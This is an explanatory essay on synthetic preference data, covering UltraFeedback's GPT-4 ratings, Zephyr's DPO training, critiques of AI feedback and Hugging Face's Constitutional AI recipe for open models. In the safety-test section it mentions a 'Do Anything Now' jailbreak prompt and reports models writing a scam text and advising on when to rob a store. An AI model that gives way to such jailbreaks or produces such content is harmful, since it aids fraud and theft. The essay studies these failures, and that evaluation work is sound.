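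Cui and colleagues also asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers. Ties were allowed, so guessing would have produced 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while two students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict in 68.6% of cases, so it represented the group's judgment at least as well as any one student did.

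GPT-4's labels still aren't equivalent to human ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but heavily biased. Different people's mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, it will do so throughout the dataset, and collecting more of its ratings won't correct the bias.

Training on the ratings made models more appealing but not much more knowledgeable. The team used UltraRM to train UltraLM-13B, an open chat model, by reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as judge, the model's average win rate over three sets of questions rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. On a smaller sample, people gave the trained model a win rate of 64.3%, while GPT-4 gave it 67.3%. But its average on 11 tests of knowledge, reading and common sense rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%. This fits Gudibande and colleagues'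 argument that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining.

### Bad marks and leaked test questions

In November 2023, the data-labelling company Argilla sorted UltraFeedback by overall score and found poor answers at the top. GPT-4 had harshly criticized these answers in its written critiques but had usually given them an overall score of 10 out of 10. In its notes to *notus-7b-v1*, a model trained on a corrected version of the dataset, Argilla reported narrowing the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Hugging Face had used these overall scores to choose its pairs.

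Argilla went back to averaging the four separate scores, which changed the preferred answer for about half the prompts. Cui and colleagues already had evidence that the overall marks were less reliable. UltraRM's accuracy on the WebGPT test had fallen from 65.2% to 62.0% when they replaced the four scores with the overall marks. One explanation they offered was that GPT-4 was shown only one answer at a time when it gave the overall marks.

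Changing half the preferred answers barely affected the finished model's benchmark scores. Argilla repeated Zephyr's training with the new pairs, and the resulting model, Notus, scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval and 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with Zephyr's 90.6% and 7.34. Two thousand faulty scores can't explain why the preferred answer changed for some 30,000 prompts. Most of the changes were probably between two good answers that GPT-4 had scored almost equally, so it didn't much matter which one the model learned to prefer.

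A later audit, *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), found more doubtful labels by scoring the pairs in five open datasets with a separate reward model. In UltraFeedback and three of the others, the model scored the rejected answer higher in 20% to 30% of pairs. One of those three, HelpSteer, has human ratings, so the disagreement is not limited to GPT-4's labels.

The dataset also contained questions from TruthfulQA, which many developers used to test their finished models. Cui and colleagues had checked for overlap with three other test sets, removed 48 matching examples and advised users to run their own checks. Argilla had already trained Notus when researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) pointed out the problem, and it warned that the model's TruthfulQA score was probably inaccurate. Argilla later published a version of the dataset without those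 questions.

### A standard ingredient

These faults did not stop developers from using the dataset. Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the wave of models trained by DPO. Djuhera and colleagues chose it for their audit partly because it appeared often in research papers. Melikidze and colleagues name Zephyr and Ai2's Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 as models trained with this kind of data, in which one model scores answers from a pool of other models.

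UltraFeedback's rating method spread along with its data. Argilla built the method into distilabel, its open labelling tool. In one sample script, GPT-4 rates answers from Zephyr and Notus, two models that had already been trained on GPT-4's ratings.

Training on UltraFeedback also raised models' scores on the tests that developers watched. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, Lambert wrote that more DPO training on the dataset kept raising scores on tests like AlpacaEval. He thought it was premature to call this overfitting, as some people did. But GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval, so a model that had learned GPT-4's preferences had an advantage there.

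### Open-weight raters in 2026

Developers no longer need GPT-4 to rate answers. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze and colleagues used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and kept UltraFeedback's four criteria. They compared Qwen3-235B with other open raters on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a rater can identify the better answers.

| Rater | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6% |
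| Qwen3-32B | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.4% |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 83.9% |

The three general chat models scored within four points of each other, so a team could use one far smaller than Qwen3-235B and lose little on this test. The Skywork model scored highest, but in early experiments its ratings produced much worse chat models, and the researchers chose Qwen3-235B instead.

They also reversed one of the Tsinghua team's techniques. When they let Qwen3-235B reason before scoring, it became so certain that for 88% of prompts it put all its probability on a single digit for every quality. Many good answers then tied. They therefore told it to reply with a digit alone and calculated the score as

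score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5),

where p(k) is the probability that the model gave to the digit k. A model that is 60% sure of a 5 and 40% sure of a 4 thus gives 4.6, which separates answers that would both have received a 5. Leaving out the reasoning also made rating about 15 times faster.

The new ratings worked about as well as GPT-4's. Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the original UltraFeedback pairs, and its average on four tests rose by 3.7 points. When they instead used new answers rated by Qwen3-235B and chose pairs by the same rule, the average rose by 3.6 points. The new answers came from newer models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rater.

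The choice of pairs mattered much more. Choosing pairs with a large expected gap in quality increased the gain to 12.7 points, mostly on AlpacaEval 2. A method with no rater, which always preferred the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one, did slightly better, at 13.7 points. But that method worked poorly for training a reward model, raising the RewardBench 2 score by only 10 points, compared with 29.5 for the original UltraFeedback pairs.

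Rating has also become cheap. Melikidze and colleagues estimated that Qwen3-235B needed 600 processor-hours to score 30 answers to each of about 61,000 prompts on all four qualities, about 7 million scores in all. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs $1,800, about a tenth of the estimated price of GPT-4's one million scores. A team could now afford to rewrite the rubrics, add one for harmlessness and rate the whole dataset again.

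## Zephyr, and whether GPT-4's ratings were needed

In October 2023, Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench it beat Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times its size and had been trained on over a million human comparisons. This suggested that GPT-4's ratings could replace human feedback at a lower cost. But in February 2024, a team from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute found that fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers, without any ratings, worked at least as well.

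### A recipe made from free parts

In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) said they avoided human feedback because of its cost. Open models trained on human feedback did better on chat benchmarks than distilled ones, but Meta had collected its feedback "at enormous cost". Tunstall's team wanted the benefit of preference data without paying people for it.

Tunstall and colleagues did not explain why the feedback should come from a stronger model. They assumed "access to a larger teacher model" throughout and cited neither Constitutional AI nor Dromedary. Convenience probably mattered a lot, since the dialogues and ratings they needed were already free to download. The base model, Mistral 7B, was also free to download, and the French company Mistral AI had released it only a few weeks earlier. They considered it the best base model of its size and noted that it matched a 34-billion-parameter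 LLaMA on many language tasks.

Zephyr's developers first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5. They then trained it with DPO on one pair of answers for each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts. They picked each rejected answer at random because always taking the worst would have made the pairs less varied and too easy to tell apart.

A training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors. At the roughly $4 per processor-hour that the Alpaca team had paid, that is about $130 to $260. (Nathan Lambert, who later praised UltraFeedback's influence, was one of Zephyr's authors.)

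### UltraChat: GPT-3.5 on both sides of the conversation

UltraChat, like UltraFeedback, came from Tsinghua University. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*. They wanted long conversations on every kind of request, without using questions from real people, so they had one copy of GPT-3.5 play the user and another play the assistant. They collected 1,468,352 dialogues this way.

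The team put most of its effort into the opening lines, which set each conversation's topic. For factual questions, ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics and 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then wrote ten questions per subtopic and ten more similar to each of those. The team also had it write questions about the 10,000 people, places and things mentioned most often in Wikipedia. Other openings asked for one of 20 kinds of writing, or for help with a passage taken from the web.

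The copy playing the user tended to start acting as the assistant. Ding and colleagues prevented this by giving it a personality and, in writing tasks, restating what it was supposed to ask for. They also deleted exchanges of "Thank you" and "You're welcome", which made the simulated users sound too polite.

The finished dialogues average 1,467 tokens, so the whole dataset contains about 2.2 billion tokens. Hugging Face paid nothing to generate this text, which would have cost about $4,300 at ChatGPT's spring 2023 price, plus the cost of reprocessing the conversation at every turn.

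### Filtering out ChatGPT's stock phrases

Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face first trained on all of UltraChat. The resulting model capitalised words wrongly and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalisation errors, which affected about 5% of the data, and filtered out responses with such phrases. This left about 200,000 dialogues, or one in seven.

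The filtering also removed some of OpenAI's policy. According to Hugging Face's documentation page for the model, *zephyr-7b-beta*, removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but also made it likely to produce "problematic text" on request. ChatGPT uses similar phrases to refuse requests and to disclaim personal experience, so a filter aimed at the disclaimers can easily remove refusals too.

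A developer that distils can therefore delete some of the teacher's values with a text filter, at almost no cost, but it still has no values of its own to replace them with.

### How DPO learns from a pair of answers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers could reach the goal of ordinary RLHF without using a reward model or generating answers during training.

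They began with RLHF's usual objective, the average reward minus β times the model's drift from its starting point. For any reward r, the model that maximises it is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer. The trained model gives that answer probability π(y | x), and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model gave it before this stage. The number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from π_ref. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to x, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum in practice because there are far too many possible answers.

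Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

(The first version of the Zephyr paper prints this formula without the first logarithm, which is a misprint. The objective printed below it is correct.)

A reward model predicts which of two answers people prefer from the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. This leaves a loss that a developer can compute:

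loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and σ is the logistic function. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. Both models only have to compute the probability of each answer, which is why Hugging Face could train Zephyr in an afternoon.

Suppose β is 0.1, the value Hugging Face used, and partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model is then about seven times as likely as before to produce the preferred answer, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The difference in reward is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. The logistic function turns 0.5 into 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47.

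| Log-ratio, preferred answer | Log-ratio, rejected answer | Difference in reward | Loss | Weight of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The first row shows every pair at the start of training. The last column gives the weight that DPO applies when it makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Pairs the model ranks wrongly get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weighting out, the model could degenerate.

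The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further, as happened with Zephyr. In Hugging Face's published training log, the average reward on held-out pairs ended at −4.5 for preferred answers and −8.3 for rejected ones. With β at 0.1, the log-ratios were about −45 and −83, so Zephyr had become much less likely to write even the answers GPT-4 preferred, at least word for word.

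The log also shows severe overfitting. By the end, the loss on the training pairs was below 0.01, but on the held-back pairs it was 0.75, worse than the 0.69 at the start. Zephyr still ranked 78% of the held-back pairs as GPT-4 had, but on the rest it often disagreed with GPT-4 by a wide margin, which raises the loss sharply. Tunstall and colleagues were surprised to find that overfitting didn't lower Zephyr's scores on the chat benchmarks. One pass over the pairs gave an MT-Bench score of 7.00, and three passes gave 7.34.

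### Why DPO needed fine-tuning first

Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways to find out what each stage contributed. They made one pass over the data in each stage.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Fine-tuning on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

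DPO failed when it was the only training stage. The model could answer a question about overtaking someone in a race, but then kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns. It had not seen enough finished conversations to learn where an answer ends. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's dialogues taught it this and accounts for most of the final score.

DPO's own contribution was smaller and less certain. Tunstall and colleagues described a large increase on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval score rose by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error of about 1.2. The MT-Bench score rose by 0.36, and chance may explain part of that gain because the test uses only 160 answers. The finished model, which had three passes of DPO training and reached 90.6% on AlpacaEval, is stronger evidence for DPO.

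The third row bears on whether the ratings were necessary. If GPT-4's scores had served mainly to pick out good answers, imitating the top-rated answers should have helped, but it made the model worse. One possible reason is that many of those answers weren't very good. Four of 17 models answered each UltraFeedback prompt, so GPT-4 answered only about a quarter of the prompts. For the rest, the top-rated answer was the best of four from weaker models. Hugging Face did not try fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone, though GPT-4-LLM, a public collection of some 61,000 examples, existed by May 2023, when Ding and colleagues compared it with UltraChat.

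### Strong at chat, weak at arithmetic

The finished Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. On AlpacaEval, Llama 2 Chat was slightly ahead, with 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%. A company that wanted a pleasant chatbot could now get one for a few hundred dollars of computing, without the human comparisons that Meta had probably paid millions for.

Zephyr did much worse than closed models on the mathematics and coding questions in MT-Bench. It solved 12.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Its smaller size also lowered its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, where it answered 61.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.8% for Llama 2 Chat.

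DPO did sometimes improve the model's reasoning. In one example, the model had to work out a start-up's total software spending over two years, given that it spent $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. The fine-tuned model answered $16,000. After DPO, it worked through both years and answered $12,000. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that they picked this example to make the point, and the GSM8K score suggests it was not typical.

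"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" lists the use of GPT-4 as a judge as the study's main limitation, because GPT-4 was known to favour models distilled from it and answers that were long but possibly wrong. Zephyr was trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also marked two of the tests used to evaluate it, so its lead over Llama 2 Chat on those tests probably overstates how much better people would have found it.

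### No safety training

Tunstall and colleagues focused on making Zephyr helpful and left safety for later work. They wrote that safety was "technically more challenging" for a method that relies on other models' outputs, because suitable data is harder to curate.

That explanation is only partly convincing. Bianchi and colleagues needed no more than 1,000 safe responses to make a LLaMA model much safer, and finding a thousand good refusals would have been much less work than filtering 1.5 million dialogues. The MT-Bench score may have been another reason, since Hugging Face reported that removing the datasets' alignment had raised it, but the team did not give this as a reason.

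When Tunstall and colleagues asked Zephyr for a scam text message, it wrote one promising a free iPhone in return for bank details, then added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. The version without DPO wrote a similar message with no disclaimer. The team thought that adding harmful requests to the DPO data would probably help.

Nobody had really decided how Zephyr should treat harmful requests, though writing a set of principles would at least have forced somebody to choose. Hugging Face had filtered the data for helpfulness, and the Tsinghua team had not asked GPT-4 to score harmlessness.

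### Zephyr and Dromedary-2

Dromedary-2, the self-aligned model from Sun and colleagues, appeared in the same month and scored almost the same.

| | Zephyr | Dromedary-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
| Source of training answers | GPT-3.5 | Its own base model |
| Source of preferences | GPT-4 | Itself, plus 320,000 existing comparisons |
| Last stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
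| MT-Bench before the last stage | 6.64 | 6.91 |
| MT-Bench, final | 7.34 | 7.37 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.6% | 88.3% |
| Processor-hours | 32 to 64 per run | Up to about 2,500, plus reinforcement learning |

Zephyr was the obvious choice for a developer comparing the finished models. It matched Dromedary-2's scores with a tenth of the parameters, so it ran on one gaming card instead of several data-centre processors. Hugging Face also released it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Zephyr was also simpler to retrain. Dromedary-2's reinforcement learning needed four models at once: the chat model, its original version, the reward model and a model that estimates future rewards. Sun and colleagues had to compress them to fit all four on one processor. They left simpler methods such as DPO for later work.

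The scores are much weaker evidence of which method works better, because the two projects differed in almost everything. Mistral 7B was an unusually strong base model for its size. Mistral AI's chat version, which had no preference training, scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, almost the same as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Much of Zephyr's apparent efficiency may therefore come from Mistral AI's base model.

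The training conversations also differed. UltraChat's dialogues are full of follow-up questions, which make up half of MT-Bench. Sun and colleagues kept only the first question from each conversation they used. Dromedary-2 averaged 7.77 on first questions and 6.96 on follow-ups, a bigger drop than ChatGPT's or Llama 2 Chat's. Sun and colleagues could have narrowed this drop by training on longer conversations, without a teacher model.

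Using GPT-4 as the judge complicates the comparison further. GPT-4 had rated Zephyr's training data, which gave Zephyr an advantage, but Sun and colleagues had rewarded Dromedary-2 for long answers, which GPT-4 also tends to rate highly. A gap of 0.03 points between two such models is meaningless. A fair test would have trained the same base model both ways and asked people to judge the results, and neither team did this.

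The processor-hours also understate Zephyr's total cost, since they leave out what the Tsinghua researchers spent on its data. By the estimates above, they spent roughly $25,000 on UltraFeedback and at least $4,300 on UltraChat. Generating Dromedary-2's answers would have cost $2,300 to $6,900. Supervision from OpenAI's models was probably more expensive overall, but the Tsinghua team had already paid for it and released the data for free.

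### GPT-4's answers against GPT-4's ratings

Zephyr's developers fine-tuned it on answers from GPT-3.5, then used DPO to train it on ratings from the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the DPO stage seemed to work so well only because it made up for the weaker model's answers in the first stage. Three of the six researchers had helped to invent DPO, so they had no obvious reason to play it down.

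The researchers took about 46,000 single questions from ShareGPT, which came with GPT-3.5's answers, and had GPT-4 answer them too. They then trained several base models, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek models, in four ways.

| Teacher's answers | GPT-4's ratings | Result on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Lowest |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | Remaining 90% | Often more than 10 points higher |
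| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as GPT-3.5's answers with ratings, or better |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | Remaining 90% | Little or no better than GPT-4's answers alone |

In the runs with ratings, Sharma and colleagues used only 10% of the prompts for fine-tuning, because a test on Llama 7B had shown that more examples added very little. This left most of the prompts for DPO. Their setup also favored DPO more than usual, because they took one answer in each pair from the teacher and one from the student. Developers normally have the student write both, but the mixed pairs produced better models.

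The first two rows reproduce Hugging Face's finding of a clear gain from GPT-4's ratings, except with Llama 7B, which gained little. But replacing GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's produced an equal or larger gain for every base model. Once GPT-4 had written the answers, adding its ratings made almost no further difference. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" attributes the gains from AI feedback "virtually entirely" in its abstract to the use of a weaker model for the answers than for the feedback. Its conclusion describes the gains only as a possible artifact of this mismatch. The more cautious claim fits the evidence better for Zephyr, because the study did not retrain Zephyr or test UltraFeedback's more detailed ratings.

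### Why the ratings added so little

Sharma and colleagues explained the result with a toy problem in which 100 possible answers to a question are ranked from worst to best. A strong teacher usually gives answers ranked near 80th, and a weak student gives answers ranked near 40th. One student copies 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another compares 500,000 pairs of its own answers, is correctly told which answer in each pair is better, and shifts towards the better ones.

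The student that copied the teacher's answers did better on average. The other student improved, but it almost never produced an answer as good as the teacher's, so it had few such answers to reinforce. Recognising a better answer helps little if all the candidates are mediocre. The researchers noted that the outcome could reverse if the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher.

They also checked whether Llama 7B had gained so little because its own answers made poor training pairs. They swapped the pairs, so that Llama learned from ratings of Mistral's answers and Mistral from ratings of Llama's.

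| Model trained | On pairs with Llama 7B's answers | On pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the base model moved the win rate by more than 23 points, compared with under three for changing the pairs. This is further reason to doubt that the ratings contributed much to Zephyr's score. It is also hard to reconcile with the toy problem, where the result depends entirely on the quality of the available answers. Sharma and colleagues suggested that a base model's internal representations may limit how much it can learn from preferences, but they didn't test this directly.

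This result does not carry over to human feedback, which has repeatedly improved on fine-tuning alone. People find it tiring to write long, well-informed answers but can easily recognise one, so their ratings contain information that their written answers lack. GPT-4 can write such answers without fatigue, and they are already close to the ones it rates highly, so its ratings add less.

Rating answers can even cost more than writing one, because the model has to read all the candidates first. At GPT-4's 2023 prices and UltraFeedback's average lengths, one answer cost about 2.4 cents, so answering every prompt would have cost about $1,500, or perhaps $2,700 if GPT-4's answers were twice as long as the average. GPT-4's scores cost around $17,500. If Sharma and colleagues are right, the Tsinghua team could have collected GPT-4's answers instead and helped open developers at least as much at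 far lower cost, though nobody knew this in 2023.

### How far to trust the result

In every run with ratings, the same model, using the same prompt, rated the training pairs and judged the finished student models. Sharma and colleagues chose this setup so that the students would be judged by the standard they were trained on. This should have favoured the students trained on ratings, so it is more striking that they did not do better.

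But GPT-4 also judged student models trained to imitate its answers, which risks the favouritism that *Preference Leakage* later measured. The Claude experiment has the same problem, because Claude was both teacher and judge. Having Claude or people judge GPT-4's students would have helped separate the quality of their answers from their similarity to GPT-4's. AlpacaEval also didn't correct for length at the time, so training on GPT-4's answers may have raised scores partly by teaching students to write more.

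The training data was also narrow. It contained only single questions, and the researchers cut each question and answer to a combined 512 tokens. They searched for a good learning rate for fine-tuning but used one fixed setting for DPO, which could have made DPO's results slightly worse. The main finding is still plausible, especially since it held across several families of base models, but these limitations leave the size of the effect uncertain.

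Even with these doubts, the study weakens the case for using GPT-4 as a rater much more than the case for using it as a teacher. It also suggests a problem for self-alignment, because a model that ranks its own answers is like the weaker student in the toy problem, and its rankings are less reliable than GPT-4's. Dromedary-2 still gained almost half a point on MT-Bench this way, so a large base model could improve somewhat. A developer with a 7-billion-parameter model and a free choice of method would have had trouble finding a better one than training directly on GPT-4's answers.

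Developers may also collect ratings for reasons other than quality. In the version of their paper presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Sharma and colleagues added that developers could use AI feedback to instil safe behaviour cheaply and automatically. A developer can write down what the rater should reward, whereas copied answers reflect the teacher's choices. That advantage doesn't depend on GPT-4, since any model that can apply a written rule could do the rating.

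## Hugging Face's Constitutional AI recipe for open models

On 1 February 2024, just over three months after Zephyr came out, members of the same Hugging Face group published *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, a recipe for training an open model to follow written principles. It addressed safety, which Zephyr's developers had left for later, by adapting Anthropic's method, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, to a 7-billion-parameter model.

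The Hugging Face team wrote that consumer products need guardrails, and that Anthropic's method lets developers define principles instead of collecting expensive human feedback. It also wanted to learn how to add "more personalised alignment" to open models. Its stated motives therefore included control over values but not independence from OpenAI, and it kept using data from OpenAI's models to make its own model helpful.

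### From one prompt to two training examples

The recipe needs a chat model that follows instructions and preferably has no safety training. The team chose Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mistral AI's chat version of Mistral 7B, which was helpful and had few guardrails. In the team's main example, a user asks how to steal an iPhone from an Apple Store.

1. The model answers the question, starting with advice on choosing a phone that won't attract attention.
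2. A script asks the model whether the request drew out anything illegal or dangerous, and how it should have responded.
3. The script asks for a rewrite without the offending content. The new answer explains that stealing is unethical and against the law.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team paired the question with the rewritten answer. For DPO, it used the rewritten answer as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one.

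Hugging Face took a shortcut in building its DPO pairs by assuming that the rewrite was better than the first answer, whereas Anthropic had used a model to judge each pair. The assumption fails when the model doesn't detect a problem in its first answer, as in an example the team published. Such a pair may contain two harmful answers, with one marked as preferred.

Hugging Face took about 42,600 prompts from Anthropic's public collection of attempts to provoke bad answers, such as a request for English swear words. The team used half for fine-tuning and half for DPO. An answer, a critique and a rewrite for each prompt make about 128,000 texts. Dromedary's developers had generated about 726,000 texts with a model nine times the size. Hugging Face didn't report its costs, but this was clearly a much smaller job.

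### Why the principles needed worked examples

The team wrote that a developer in theory only has to supply the principles, but in practice Mistral-7B-Instruct could begin a rewrite with a phrase like "sure, here is a revised response". A model trained on such rewrites would learn to open its answers that way. The team therefore showed Mistral worked examples of the whole exchange, and made its own because Anthropic's were for quite different models. It found that small models especially needed either such examples, a careful system prompt, or to have their output cleaned up.

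In one worked example, a user asks for ideas for pranking their boss. The first answer lists ten pranks, including sending clients fake documents in the boss's name. The critique is that such pranks could cause stress, embarrassment and damaged reputations. The revised answer repeats these warnings and suggests no pranks.

Another developer might have kept the harmless pranks. The worked example shows a format but also sets a policy on pranks that someone reading only the principles could easily miss.

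### A safety test with ten prompts

The team trained the base version of Mistral 7B on a mixture of ordinary conversations and constitutional data (the rewritten answers). It then gave the finished models ten provocative prompts, such as how to steal a neighbour's pet or what to lie about on a résumé. It also tried adding a system prompt that told the model to refrain from harmful answers, and a jailbreak that told it to play a character who can "Do Anything Now". The table shows how many of the ten answers avoided undesirable content.

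| Model | Prompt alone | With safety prompt | With jailbreak | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional, fine-tuning and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Constitutional, fine-tuning only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Baseline, fine-tuning and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The constitutional data probably helped. If it had made no difference, a gap as large as ten passes against five would occur only about 3% of the time. But ten prompts are too few to establish how safe the model was. A model that gave harmful answers to a quarter of such prompts would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. The prompts also resembled the training prompts, because they came from a held-back part of the team's own dataset, and the team called the test a "vibes based evaluation". The team did not report how often the model refused harmless requests, which is a known risk of training on refusals.

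DPO made no difference here, since fine-tuning alone gave the same four scores. The safety prompt didn't help the baseline either. The team said the prompt added a few safety keywords to the answers but didn't stop the harmful content.

The team found no clear loss of helpfulness on MT-Bench. Adding 15% of the constitutional data raised the fine-tuned model's score from about 6.25 to 6.38, and larger shares raised it further. The team put the 15% at about 32,000 examples, but 15% of the 21,300 examples in the fine-tuning half is about 3,200, so this looks like a misplaced decimal point. The gain was small, and Hugging Face thought it probably came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the fairly strong model that had written the rewrites. The base model was being trained on the outputs of a better-trained model from the same family, which is a mild form of distillation.

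### What still came from OpenAI's models

The recipe supplemented distillation. Most of its training data was the same as Zephyr's, and most of its other components also came from outside Hugging Face.

| Ingredient | Origin |
|---|---|
| Base model and chat model | Mistral AI |
| General conversations | GPT-3.5, through UltraChat |
| General preferences | GPT-4's ratings, through UltraFeedback |
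| Principles and provocative prompts | Anthropic |
| Answers, critiques and rewrites | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| Worked examples | Hugging Face |

The fine-tuning mixture combined UltraChat's 200,000 conversations with the constitutional examples, which made up at most a tenth of the mixture, and under 2% at the 15% setting. The team said it chose UltraChat because training on it tends to produce helpful models, and that other data would work if it contained enough helpful examples to balance the rewrites.

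Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, the documentation page for the finished model, lists UltraFeedback alongside the constitutional data for the DPO stage. Judging by the training log, each pass covered about 66,000 pairs. At most 21,300 of them could have been constitutional, so at least two-thirds came from UltraFeedback, whose pairs GPT-4 had rated.

Hugging Face had an alternative to UltraChat. In November 2023 it released No Robots, a set of 10,000 instructions and answers written entirely by people, according to Ecosyste.ms' *alignment-handbook*, which reproduces the README for Hugging Face's training recipes. With No Robots and the constitutional data, the group could have trained a chat model without any OpenAI outputs. It didn't report trying this, so nobody knows how much helpfulness the model would have lost.

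Others who used the recipe kept the mixture. Moodley and Kapros (2025), in *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, describe a one-month course project that took them four or five hours a week. They mixed the ready-made constitutional data with UltraChat for fine-tuning and with UltraFeedback for DPO. Each stage took a little over an hour for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on one 24-gigabyte processor. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, another small project, combined 3,000 of the provocative prompts per stage with 800 samples each from UltraChat and UltraFeedback. *Multilingual Constitutional AI* used a version of UltraFeedback in eight languages.

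Moodley and Kapros wrote that the published dataset saved them "a fair bit of work". Self-generated data could be as convenient as distilled data once someone else had made and published it, but little of it was available to download until February 2024.

Interest in the recipe still seems to have been low. A later snapshot of Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook* page showed 110 downloads for the fine-tuned constitutional model and 4,630 for the equivalent Zephyr model. By July 2025 the group had added six more recipes to its collection, including two for new Zephyr models, and its README doesn't mention a constitution for any of the six.

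### Two new principles and a sarcastic model

To show that developers could change the principles, the team imitated Grok, xAI's chatbot, which tends to answer improper requests with sarcasm. The team edited two of Anthropic's principles, one to make the model call out insensitive or sexist content sarcastically and the other to make it refuse help with crimes "with a bit of humor". It then generated a new dataset and trained on it.

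The style changed as intended. When asked how to embezzle money, the model that wrote the training data warned against "a joyride to 'Embezzlementville'". The fine-tuned model avoided undesirable content on nine of the ten test prompts before DPO and on all ten afterward.

The substance of the rewritten answers was less reliable. One prompt asked whether morning or night was better for robbing a convenience store. The rewritten answer insulted the user's intelligence, then recommended night because fewer people would be around. The team published this exchange as one of its funny examples and included the answer in the training data for the model to imitate. A sarcastic rewrite can sound disapproving without refusing the request, and no judge checked for this.

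The effect of the two principles alone is also hard to determine, because the team changed the worked examples too. In one new example, the assistant answers a complaint about people on welfare with "Oh honey, are you under a lot of stress?" A model could learn the tone from that line without being given the principle.

After DPO, the model answered sometimes in the ordinary style and sometimes in the sarcastic one. Hugging Face suspected this happened because UltraFeedback's answers were in the ordinary style. It also found the DPO model overtrained and too snarky, and recommended the fine-tuned model without DPO.

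Even so, this was more control than a developer got from copying ChatGPT. The team could state a behaviour in a sentence, regenerate the data with an open model and see the result, without paying OpenAI or asking anyone's permission. The team demonstrated this for the tone of a refusal, but did not test whether editing a principle could change the model's position on a contested question, or which of Anthropic's principles mattered. *C3AI* (2025) produced an effective constitution with 15 of 58 candidate principles, so developers could probably drop much of a long list.

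### Could the models of 2023 criticise themselves?

*Mistral 7B* reports that the base model in Hugging Face's recipe outperformed the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark tested. Earlier in 2023, a developer with only the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA might reasonably have expected self-critique to fail.

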